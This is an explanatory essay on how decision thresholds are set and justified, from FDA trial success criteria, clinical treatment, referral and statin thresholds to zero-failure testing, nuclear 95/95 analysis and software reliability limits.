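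However, a company that can argue for its own level will usually want a lenient one. The FDA therefore expects companies to justify the level and agree on it with the agency before the trial. Case-by-case negotiation also makes approval harder to predict, which matters to companies about to spend $100 million on a trial.

### Bayesian success criteria

Bayesian statistics brings prior knowledge into the analysis of the trial itself. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible size of effect was before the trial, and combines it with the results to obtain a posterior distribution. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in January, typically expresses success as

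Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability the company must reach. The draft describes three ways to choose a and c.

A company can calibrate a and c to the type I error rate, the chance that a useless drug passes. It sets a to zero if it wants to show that the drug is better than the alternative, and chooses c to keep the error rate at 2.5%. In a simple trial with a prior that contains no information, c is 0.975 and the test is practically the same as the ordinary test. Viele (2026) reports in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* that most Bayesian trials at the FDA have worked this way.

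Calibration makes less sense when the prior contains results from earlier trials. Suppose an earlier trial found an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1, and a new trial of the same size finds 1.5. On its own, the new trial falls short of the usual 1.96 standard errors. Combining the two gives an estimate of 1.75 with a standard error of 0.71, and a 99.3% probability that the drug works, which is above the required probability, c, of 97.5%. But if the drug is useless and the earlier result was luck, the new trial has a 22% chance of bringing the combined probability above c. To reduce that chance to 2.5%, c would have to rise to 99.7%. The new trial would then need a result of 1.96 on its own, so the earlier data would make no difference.

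If the prior is a fair summary of what was known, the company and the FDA can instead interpret the posterior probability directly. A 98% probability that the drug works leaves a 2% probability that it doesn't, and they decide whether 2% is small enough for the disease in question. This answers the question that patients and doctors have, but the probability depends on the prior. In the example, an analyst who thought the earlier trial was badly run would calculate a different probability from the same data.

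The remaining option is to base the criteria on benefits and risks. The company can raise *a* until the benefit clearly outweighs the side effects, or it can quantify the harm from each kind of wrong decision and choose the rule with the lowest expected harm, as in the calculation for pancreatic cancer. Viele seems right to argue that this option can't really be separated from interpreting the probability directly, because nobody can judge whether a 2% chance of error is small enough without considering how much harm the error would do.

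The FDA has some experience with priors based on earlier data. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for a recurring bowel infection, after a trial whose main analysis included results from an earlier one. It has much less experience with formally weighing harms, an option in its draft guidance. Witold (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, a post on a statistics blog, welcomes the option but points out that the draft covers it so briefly that a company could hardly design a trial around it. RAPS reports that BIO has asked the FDA to clarify when it expects companies to calibrate to the type I error rate and when they may do otherwise.

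### Ruling out a worse drug

Sometimes a company only needs to show that its drug is not much worse than an existing one, perhaps because the new drug is cheaper or easier to take. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so the company chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss of benefit. The drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

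Regulators set the margin in two steps. Suppose earlier trials found that the existing drug prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 8. Regulators usually start from the cautious end, 4, because a new drug that lost all of that benefit might be no better than a placebo. They then decide how much of the benefit the new drug must keep. If it must keep half, the margin is 2 deaths per 100 patients. A trial that finds 0.5 extra deaths per 100, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.8, passes because the whole interval is below 2. A trial that finds no difference, with an interval from −2.5 to 2.5, fails because it was too small to rule out more than 2 extra deaths per 100.

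The calculation relies on the existing drug working as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. If the patients are different, or many of them stop taking their pills, the two drugs can look alike because neither works. A trial designed to show a difference doesn't have this problem, since carelessness usually makes a difference harder to find. Margins can also add up. If three new drugs in a row each prevent 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients than the one before, the last will have none of the original benefit of 6.

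### The diabetes rule

The FDA used the same method to rule out harm after a scare over rosiglitazone, a drug that lowers blood sugar. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and found 43% more heart attacks among patients who took it. The size of the effect was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. In December 2008 the FDA told makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to compare the rates of heart attacks, strokes and similar events between patients taking the drug and a control group.

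The test depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates. If it was above 1.8, the company needed a large safety trial before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but generally required a trial afterwards to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the company usually needed no further trial. If 2% of patients would otherwise have such an event each year, a ratio of 1.3 means 6 extra events per 1,000 patients a year, and 1.8 means 16.

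Meeting the lower limit took a much larger or longer trial. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial needs about 122 events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to have the same chance of ruling out 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events require more than 30,000 patient-years, or roughly 10,000 patients followed for three years. The limit of 1.8 was not enough on its own, because a drug that raised the risk by 30% would still have about a 44% chance of meeting it in a trial with 122 events.

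Companies ran very large trials as a result. Three, SAVOR-TIMI 53, TECOS and EXSCEL, enrolled almost 46,000 patients in total and found that the drugs neither raised nor clearly lowered the rate of major heart problems. The rule also delayed treatments. In 2013 the FDA refused to approve a long-acting insulin, insulin degludec, until its maker provided more data on heart risk. The agency approved it in 2015, and the completed trial later found no increase in risk.

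None of the trials found that a new drug caused more heart attacks and strokes. SAVOR-TIMI 53 did find 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure, a harm not included in the main comparison. Surprisingly, some of the drugs protected the heart. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, a 2015 trial of about 7,000 patients with heart disease, empagliflozin reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38%. Doctors now prescribe it and related drugs partly for this reason. Companies might never have run such trials without the rule, so judging it only by the cost of the trials that found nothing would be unfair.

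Meanwhile, the evidence against rosiglitazone weakened. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013, after a new review of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. In 2018 the agency's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring heart trials for new diabetes drugs. The FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020 because the trials had not found the harm they were meant to detect.

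The draft that replaced it asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug before approval, including experience in older patients and those with heart or kidney disease, but sets no limit on the risk ratio. If 1% of patients had a heart attack or stroke each year, and the comparison group were the same size, there would be about 80 events across the two groups. That would probably be enough to rule out a doubling of the risk, but not a 30% increase.

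## At what risk should a doctor act?

Regulators approve a drug based on its average effect in a trial. A doctor must still decide whether to give it to a particular patient, who may not have the disease it treats. If the doctor waits for certainty, a sick patient can lose the chance of a cure, but treating everyone who might be sick exposes healthy people to side effects. Doctors therefore need to decide how likely the disease must be before they treat it.

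### The treatment threshold

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to find this probability in the 1970s. Let p be the chance that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defines B as the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a patient with the disease, so B already accounts for side effects in those patients.

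On average, treatment brings a benefit of pB and a harm of (1 − p)H. The doctor should treat if the benefit is larger, which happens when

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection, and treatment helps an infected patient nine times as much as it harms an uninfected one. The threshold for treating is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If 100 patients each have a 10% chance of infection, treating them all helps about 10 and harms about 90, and the total benefit equals the total harm. At a 15% chance, the doctor should treat, even though about 85 of every 100 such patients are not infected.

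Doctors usually do this weighing by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very likely. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be almost certain a spot on the lung is cancer before they start.

The formula requires benefit and harm to be measured on the same scale, and patients may weigh them differently. Someone who dreads a drug's side effects has a higher H, and therefore a higher threshold, than a less worried patient with the same chance of being ill.

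### When to test first

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test and treating only if it is positive. This creates two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

Let Se be the share of ill patients whom the test detects, Sp the share of healthy patients whom it clears, and T the harm the test itself does. Testing brings an average net benefit of

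p × Se × B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − T

The lower threshold is the p at which this equals zero, the value of doing nothing. The upper threshold is the p at which it equals pB − (1 − p)H, the value of treating everyone:

Lower = [(1 − Sp)H + T] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

Upper = [Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

Suppose the test for the infection gives the right result for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, and does a tenth as much harm as needless treatment. The doctor should then test patients whose chance of infection is between 2.4% and 44%. Even a harmless test would be pointless above 50%, because a patient with a negative result would still have more than a 10% chance of infection and would still need treatment. A more harmful test narrows the range from both ends. If the test did about 0.7 times as much harm as needless treatment, the range would almost vanish, and the doctor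 could again use a single threshold of 10%.

### Laboratory results that need a call

The critical values that hospital laboratories must report at once are a simpler kind of threshold. Potassium is a typical example, because too much or too little can stop the heart. Its normal range is about 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L, and laboratories commonly set the low critical limit between 2.5 and 3.0 and the high one between 6.0 and 6.5. For glucose, common limits are about 45 to 50 mg/dL and 400 to 500 mg/dL.

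Laboratories generally start from published limits when they agree their own with local doctors, and they sometimes set separate limits for children or particular wards. At Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, pathologists and clinicians reviewed the limits together, according to *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*. Limits vary between hospitals, and some of the differences matter. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, a 2026 comparison of limits for bedside tests, notes that American diabetes guidelines call for immediate treatment when glucose is below 54 mg/dL. A hospital with a limit of 45 mg/dL would not require an urgent call for a patient whose glucose was 50.

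A stricter limit catches more emergencies but also means more calls. The reported incidence of critical values was 1.1% at Siriraj and 0.96% at a large Chinese hospital. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* reports 5,723 critical values in six months, or about 31 a day. Roughly 1,000 of them were for potassium. About 80% came from urgent tests, where a doctor was probably already waiting for the result. Only 5% came from routine outpatient tests, but a call may matter most for these patients, since nobody is watching them.

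Some alarms are false. If blood cells burst in the sample tube, they release potassium, which can make a healthy patient appear to be in danger. Staff also sometimes fail to act on real alarms in time. The World Health Organization called the reporting of critical values a key safety goal in 2004, and many accreditation programmes require it, but *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals*, a study from Kuwait, describes late notification and failure to follow up as persistent problems.

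### Urgent referral for suspected cancer

Since 2015, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales, has generally recommended urgent investigation when a patient's symptoms indicate at least a 3% chance of cancer, down from about 5% previously. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* that the 3% figure came from a consensus among clinical experts, who wanted to find more cancers early without overwhelming hospitals or causing needless anxiety.

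Under Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a threshold of 5% is right if urgent referral helps a patient with cancer 19 times as much as it harms one without. A threshold of 3% implies that it helps about 32 times as much.

*The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021) examined what a still lower threshold would do by searching the 2016 records of about 151,000 English patients aged 40 or over for signs of 11 common cancers. Some patients had signs of several cancers and were counted more than once.

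| Threshold | Eligible per 100,000 people | Eligible for suspected stomach or oesophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5,682 | 140 |
| 2% | 6,156 | 165 |
| 1% | 12,932 | 3,342 |

Lowering the threshold to 2% would add 8% to the total, which Moore and colleagues consider manageable. Lowering it to 1% would more than double the total, because it would bring in many common symptoms. The number of patients eligible because of suspected stomach or oesophageal cancer would rise about 24-fold, and family doctors have no simple test to tell which of them need an endoscopy. The study did not measure how many lives earlier diagnosis would save.

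There is little evidence on what the 2015 change achieved. Nicholson and colleagues say that robust evaluation is lacking and that existing research found minimal changes in the time to diagnosis. But Moore and colleagues cite one of those studies as showing faster diagnosis for some patients, particularly those with lower-risk symptoms of bowel cancer.

Who gets investigated under the 3% threshold also depends on whether doctors apply it to a group's average risk or to each patient's own risk. CA125 is a protein in the blood that can indicate ovarian cancer, and a result of 35 units or more counts as abnormal. Women with an abnormal result have a 9% chance of ovarian cancer on average, but the chance for a woman at exactly 35 is only about 1%. The risk also varies with age. At 38 units, it is about 0.6% for a 45-year-old and 3.1% for a 70-year-old. A rule based on the average would send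 both women for investigation, but a 3% threshold applied to each woman's own risk would send only the older one.

Nicholson and colleagues argue that the threshold should also vary with the test, and the formula supports this. A chest X-ray is cheap and does little harm, so it is worth doing at a lower risk of cancer than an endoscopy. The current guideline partly reflects this by allowing simple tests for bowel, lung and ovarian cancer at risks below 3%.

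### Who should take a statin?

Statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. For people who have had neither, doctors estimate their chance of having one in the next ten years. In 2014 NICE lowered the risk at which doctors should offer a statin from 20% to 10%.

When NICE reviewed the evidence again in 2023, its committee found that statins were also cost-effective for people with a risk below 10%. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* explains why the committee kept the threshold anyway. Only about half of people with a risk of 10% or more were taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the committee thought that reaching more of them would prevent more disease than extending the offer to people at lower risk. But NICE now tells doctors not to rule out a statin "just because" the risk is below 10%, if the patient makes an informed choice to take one or the score may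 underestimate their risk.

The American guideline of 2026 has several thresholds, which Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise:

| Ten-year risk | Advice |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Healthy habits, though a statin is reasonable for some people with high cholesterol or a high 30-year risk |
| 3% to 5% | Consider a moderate dose |
| 5% to 10% | Take at least a moderate dose |
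| 10% or more | Take a high dose |

Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, explain how the committee arrived at 3%. It compared the heart attacks and strokes that statins prevent with the cases of diabetes they cause. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket edition, gives the figures. A moderate dose prevents 35% of heart attacks and strokes, and causes one case of diabetes for every 100 people treated for ten years. The two are equal when

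0.35 × p = 1/100

which gives a risk of 2.9%. A high dose prevents 45% but causes one case of diabetes per 33 people, and the same calculation gives about 7%.

This method treats a new case of diabetes as equal in harm to a heart attack or stroke. Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that they are not equally severe, and say that people who develop diabetes on statins were almost always close to it already. If a heart attack or stroke is three times as bad as diabetes, the threshold for a moderate dose falls to about 1%. But the calculation leaves out muscle pain, cost and the nuisance of a daily pill, which would all raise the threshold.

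The risk at which a treatment is worthwhile also depends on what it is compared with. On these figures, if 100 people with a 10% risk took a moderate dose, they would avoid 3.5 heart attacks and strokes, and one person would develop diabetes. On a high dose, they would avoid 4.5, and three people would develop diabetes. If the harms were equal, the moderate dose would be better until the risk reached about 20%. The guideline's 10% threshold for a high dose makes sense if a heart attack or stroke is about twice as bad as diabetes, which seems a modest assumption.

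A threshold also means little unless the reader knows which calculator estimated the risk. The previous American calculator overestimated many people's risk, and the new one, PREVENT, gives estimates 40% to 50% lower. In 2013 an earlier committee saw evidence of benefit at 3%, but advised considering a statin from 5% because it suspected the old calculator of overestimating. Of some 70 million Americans whose eligibility depends on their risk, about 26 million are above 5% on the old calculator and 25 million are above 3% on the new one, so the lower threshold barely changes the number of people above it. The British threshold of 10% is not directly comparable with either American threshold because it uses another calculator, QRISK3, which also counts angina and mini-strokes.

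In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the new calculator and the lower threshold for the guideline's strongest recommendation. Switching calculators while keeping the old threshold of 7.5% would have removed 10.4 million people from the group taking or advised to take a statin. Lowering the threshold to 5% restored 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. The percentage of Black adults who were in this group fell by about 4 points, compared with 1.6 points for all adults, probably because the old calculator had added risk for being Black. Diao and colleagues worry that this will widen existing gaps in treatment, since Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease more often than white Americans.

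If the weaker recommendations are included, the result reverses and 20.8 million more people qualify. Most of the increase comes from a new rule for people aged 30 to 59, who can now qualify with a 30-year risk of 10% even if their ten-year risk is low. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a separate study that counted only people without cardiovascular disease who were not yet taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. Of these, 41% were eligible to consider a statin, up from 26%.

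British and American experts disagree about this rule. NICE's committee decided against using lifetime risk to choose who gets a statin, because nobody could reliably assess how accurate the estimates were. The Americans argue that cholesterol damages arteries over decades, so treatment should start before the ten-year risk is high. That is plausible, but most statin trials lasted only a few years, so the evidence for the 30-year threshold is weaker than the evidence for the ten-year ones.

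### How many heart attacks may a doctor miss?

Americans make more than 7 million emergency visits a year for chest pain. As few as 10% of these patients have acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019, *Time to Move On*). Doctors can't keep all the others in hospital, so they need to decide how small the risk must be before they send someone home.

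*An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, the plan for a trial in Asia, cites a survey in which emergency doctors said they would tolerate missing fewer than 1% of serious cardiac events. It also cites an analysis by Jeffrey Kline and colleagues suggesting that a 2% miss rate might be acceptable because further tests do harm too. For the trial, the researchers expected 3% of patients sent home under usual care to have a cardiac event within 30 days. They would accept a faster method if they could rule out an increase of more than 1.5 percentage points, so the method could have passed with a rate well above what the surveyed doctors said they would tolerate.

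These percentages can mislead because studies divide by different groups. Suppose 1,000 people come in with chest pain, 100 have acute coronary syndrome, and the hospital sends 800 people home. If the hospital misses 2% of the patients with the syndrome, it misses 2 people. If 2% of the patients sent home have the syndrome, it has missed 16.

Family doctors in the Netherlands also want very low miss rates, but two papers that appear to describe the same survey report different figures. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* gives a target of 0.1% to 1.0%, while *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* says most would accept 0.5% to 2.5%. According to the second paper, they would also accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each real case, so at least 2% of referred patients should have the syndrome. It found that one points-based score would have led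 to 29 more referrals and 3 fewer missed cases than the doctors' own decisions, or about ten extra referrals per additional case found, which is well within the limit.

Fear of being sued can push the threshold below the level that is best for patients. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* reported in 2008 that doctors' decisions about chest pain varied and that perceived legal risk often influenced them, though it did not measure by how much. If further testing becomes worthwhile at a 2% risk, the treatment formula implies that missing a case is 49 times as bad as testing someone needlessly. A doctor who doubles that figure because a missed case could also end in a lawsuit will test at about 1%. Patients with a risk between 1% and 2% then get tests that on average do them more harm than good. Missing a heart attack is not negligent if the doctor acted as a competent professional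 would, but fear of a lawsuit still favours testing because a patient who has had one needless test has little reason to sue.

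## How much testing shows that a threshold is met?

A hospital that wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1% of heart attacks must check 299 heart attack patients and find that it missed none of them. This number comes from the same rule as the valve's 2,995 uses. Engineers also apply the rule to reactors and aircraft materials, but it is little help with flight-control software, because the test would take hundreds of thousands of years.

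### The zero-failure rule

Suppose each trial of a product fails with probability p, whatever happened in the other trials. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough trials that a product failing at exactly that rate would rarely get through them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of trials, rounded up:

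n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. For a failure probability p, the number of trials n is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). This is about 3/p when p is small, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Conversely, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 500.

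Any test that allows no failures, like the valve test, rejects many good products, so the tester may prefer to run more trials and allow a few failures. Passing any of the three tests below shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 5%.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a product with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

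The tester must choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed in advance. Suppose a tester plans 59 trials with no failures allowed, but will extend the test to 93 trials if there is one failure, and pass the product if there are no more. A product with a 5% failure rate then has a 7.5% chance of passing at one stage or the other.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent, they represent real use, and the product does not change afterwards. Software tests can easily break the first condition, because a program normally gives the same output for the same input. If a tester runs 30 different inputs ten times each and sees no failures, the repeats add no evidence. The results support an upper limit of only 9.5% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support. The three conditions also apply when engineers allow some failures, sample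 from a simulation or add prior knowledge.

### Why 95/95 contains two numbers

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear plant, the reactor loses its cooling water and the metal tubes around the fuel heat up. Since 1989, US rules have let companies predict the temperature with realistic computer models instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. The calculation must show a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted 95% as high enough, mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice.

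German analysts apply a similar criterion, under which the tubes must stay below 1,200 °C with at least 95% probability, at a stated level of confidence (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*).

To check this, analysts simulate the accident many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random. With a million runs, they could count how often the tubes exceeded 1,200 °C. But each run can be slow and expensive, so they need to know how much they can conclude from a small sample.

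*Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, traces the usual method to the American statistician Samuel Wilks, who devised it in 1941 for quality control in factories. The German company GRS brought it to reactor safety in the late 1980s. Each run has a 5% chance of giving a temperature above the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The chance that none of 59 runs does so is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Analysts can therefore be 95% confident that the hottest of 59 runs is above the 95th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. The design passes if that run stays below 1,200 °C. This is the zero-failure test again, with a run above 1,200 °C counting as a failure.

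In "95/95", the first number is the share of simulated accidents that must stay within the limit, and the second is the confidence that the sample was large enough to show it. Raising one has a very different effect from raising the other:

| Share within the limit | Confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

With unlimited runs, analysts would know exactly what share of the simulated accidents exceeded the limit and wouldn't need a confidence level, but a design could still pass if that share were 5%. Neither the confidence level nor the 5% allowance covers errors in the simulation itself, which analysts have to look for by comparing its results with experiments.

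The American rules also limit how much the tubes corrode and how much hydrogen this produces. A design could meet each of the three limits in 95% of simulated accidents and still meet all three together in only 85%. Mendizábal Sanz suggests dividing each result by its limit and keeping the largest ratio from each run. If that ratio stays below 1 in all 59 runs, the design meets all three limits together at the 95/95 level.

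The method's main drawback is that it usually overestimates the 95th percentile. On a normal curve, that percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 59 values averages about 2.3. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that this may make results overly conservative. Mendizábal Sanz counts the overestimate as an advantage for a regulator. A company that finds it too costly can do 93 runs instead and use the second-highest result, which is usually closer to the 95th percentile.

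### The strength of aircraft materials

Aircraft makers use the same two numbers to decide how much strength they can count on in a metal or composite. eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964) requires 99% probability with 95% confidence if one member's failure would destroy the component's structural integrity. If other members would safely take over the load, it requires only 90% probability with the same confidence. Engineers call the two values A-basis and B-basis strengths. Nettles's *Allowables for Structural Composites* describes the A-basis as a strength that only 1 in 100 specimens should fall below.

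If a maker assumes nothing about how strengths are distributed, the A-basis is the lowest result from 299 specimens and the B-basis is the lowest from 29. The maker can test fewer specimens by assuming a shape for the distribution. Suppose strengths follow a normal curve, and 30 specimens average 500 megapascals with a standard deviation of 20. Using standard tables, the A-basis is 3.06 standard deviations below the average, at 439 megapascals, and the B-basis is 1.78 below, at 464. If the maker knew that the true average and standard deviation were 500 and 20, the A-basis would be 453, so estimating them from only 30 specimens lowers the A-basis by about 14 megapascals.

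Testing fewer specimens is justified only if the assumed curve is right for the weakest 1%, and 30 specimens provide very little evidence about that. The rule also allows a higher value if a specimen of each individual item is tested before the item is used.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, which officials originally derived from accident rates, is one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is some 340,000 years for one unit, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year. (Test mileage for self-driving cars runs into the same arithmetic.)

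Engineers can often avoid such tests for hardware by measuring how often each part fails and multiplying the probabilities. This doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out but fails because of design mistakes that are present in every copy. Two papers from 1993 looked for a substitute for the impossible test, and both concluded that none was available.

Testers might shorten the test by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these bugs would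 take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing bugs improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that are rare and hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug that is worse than the old one, so the tester can't safely count hours of testing from before the fix.

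Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and engineers might conclude that the system was about 300 times more reliable than it was.

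Joint failures are likely because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are harder than others. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but here they do so once in 10,000.

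Testing may still be practical for some kinds of software. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be tested against a one in a billion requirement in about 16 months, if each test took a tenth of a second. They did not think this would help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Emergency shutdown systems seem better suited to such testing because they rarely have to act. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not in every case.

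Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the debate 20 years on, notes that relying on these tests means trusting both the simulator and the program that decides whether each of millions of answers is right.

### What prior knowledge can add

A Bayesian analysis can combine test results with other reasons to trust a system. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

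t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

Prior knowledge changes the formula. In a simple case, it has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free running:

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Suppose an engineer wants to claim an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. Then b, the engineer's prior belief expressed as equivalent hours of failure-free testing, must be 999,000. The test contributes only 0.1% of the support for the claim, and the rest comes from what the engineer believed before it started.

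Prior knowledge is more useful if there is a good chance that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. Suppose experts study a simple program and conclude that there is a 90% chance it has no such faults, and that a faulty version would fail about once in 10,000 hours. If the program runs for 50,000 hours without failing, the probability that it is faulty drops from 10% to less than 0.1%. But if a faulty version would fail only once in 10 million hours, the same test leaves the probability at about 10%. The expected failure rate is then one in 100 million hours, ten times aviation's limit. To justify a lower estimate, the experts would need stronger evidence, from something other than this test, that the program is free of faults.

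### Designing around the problem

If nobody can show that a component is reliable enough, engineers can try to make safety depend less on it. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check that figure with about 30,000 realistic demands. If a simple, separate shutdown system without software fails once in 1,000 demands, and the two systems are independent, both will fail together once in 10 million demands.

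Both systems can be tested, but the claim that they fail independently still needs an argument. That argument is easier to make for a computer paired with a simple electrical circuit than for two computers running different versions of the same program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions is somewhat more reliable than using a single version. Using different versions can therefore still be worthwhile, as long as nobody multiplies their failure rates to estimate the chance that they fail together.

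Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2011 to treating one in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability that anyone could ever demonstrate for software. Some reactor protection systems need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control runs on huge networks of programs, so it would be absurd to apply the same limit to both.

Design margins are another substitute for long tests. A rope that holds two tonnes in a test should hold one tonne in use, so one overload test can replace many at normal load. This doesn't work for software, because a program that handles a difficult input correctly may still fail on an easy one.

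Regulators sometimes don't rely on an overall probability. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from its usual limits because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. Instead, it requires particular design features or specific reliability tests.

### Rules for writing software

For software, regulators mostly rely on development rules that become stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. The main standard in aviation, DO-178, has five levels. Level A covers software that could cause a catastrophic failure condition, and level E covers software with no effect on safety. The current version sets 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

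None of this produces a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the one-in-a-billion calculation left out software faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one standard does not cover predictions based on how developers work because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Britain's Civil Aviation Authority still certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner with computerised flight controls, although its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software, according to *Design for Validation*.

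IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets a maximum failure rate for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without an automatic shut-off, and its owner will accept one overflow in 500 years. The shut-off may then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. The table gives the maximum rate for each level and how much failure-free testing is needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets it.

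| Level | Limit per demand | Demands needed | Limit per hour of continuous use | Years needed for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 |

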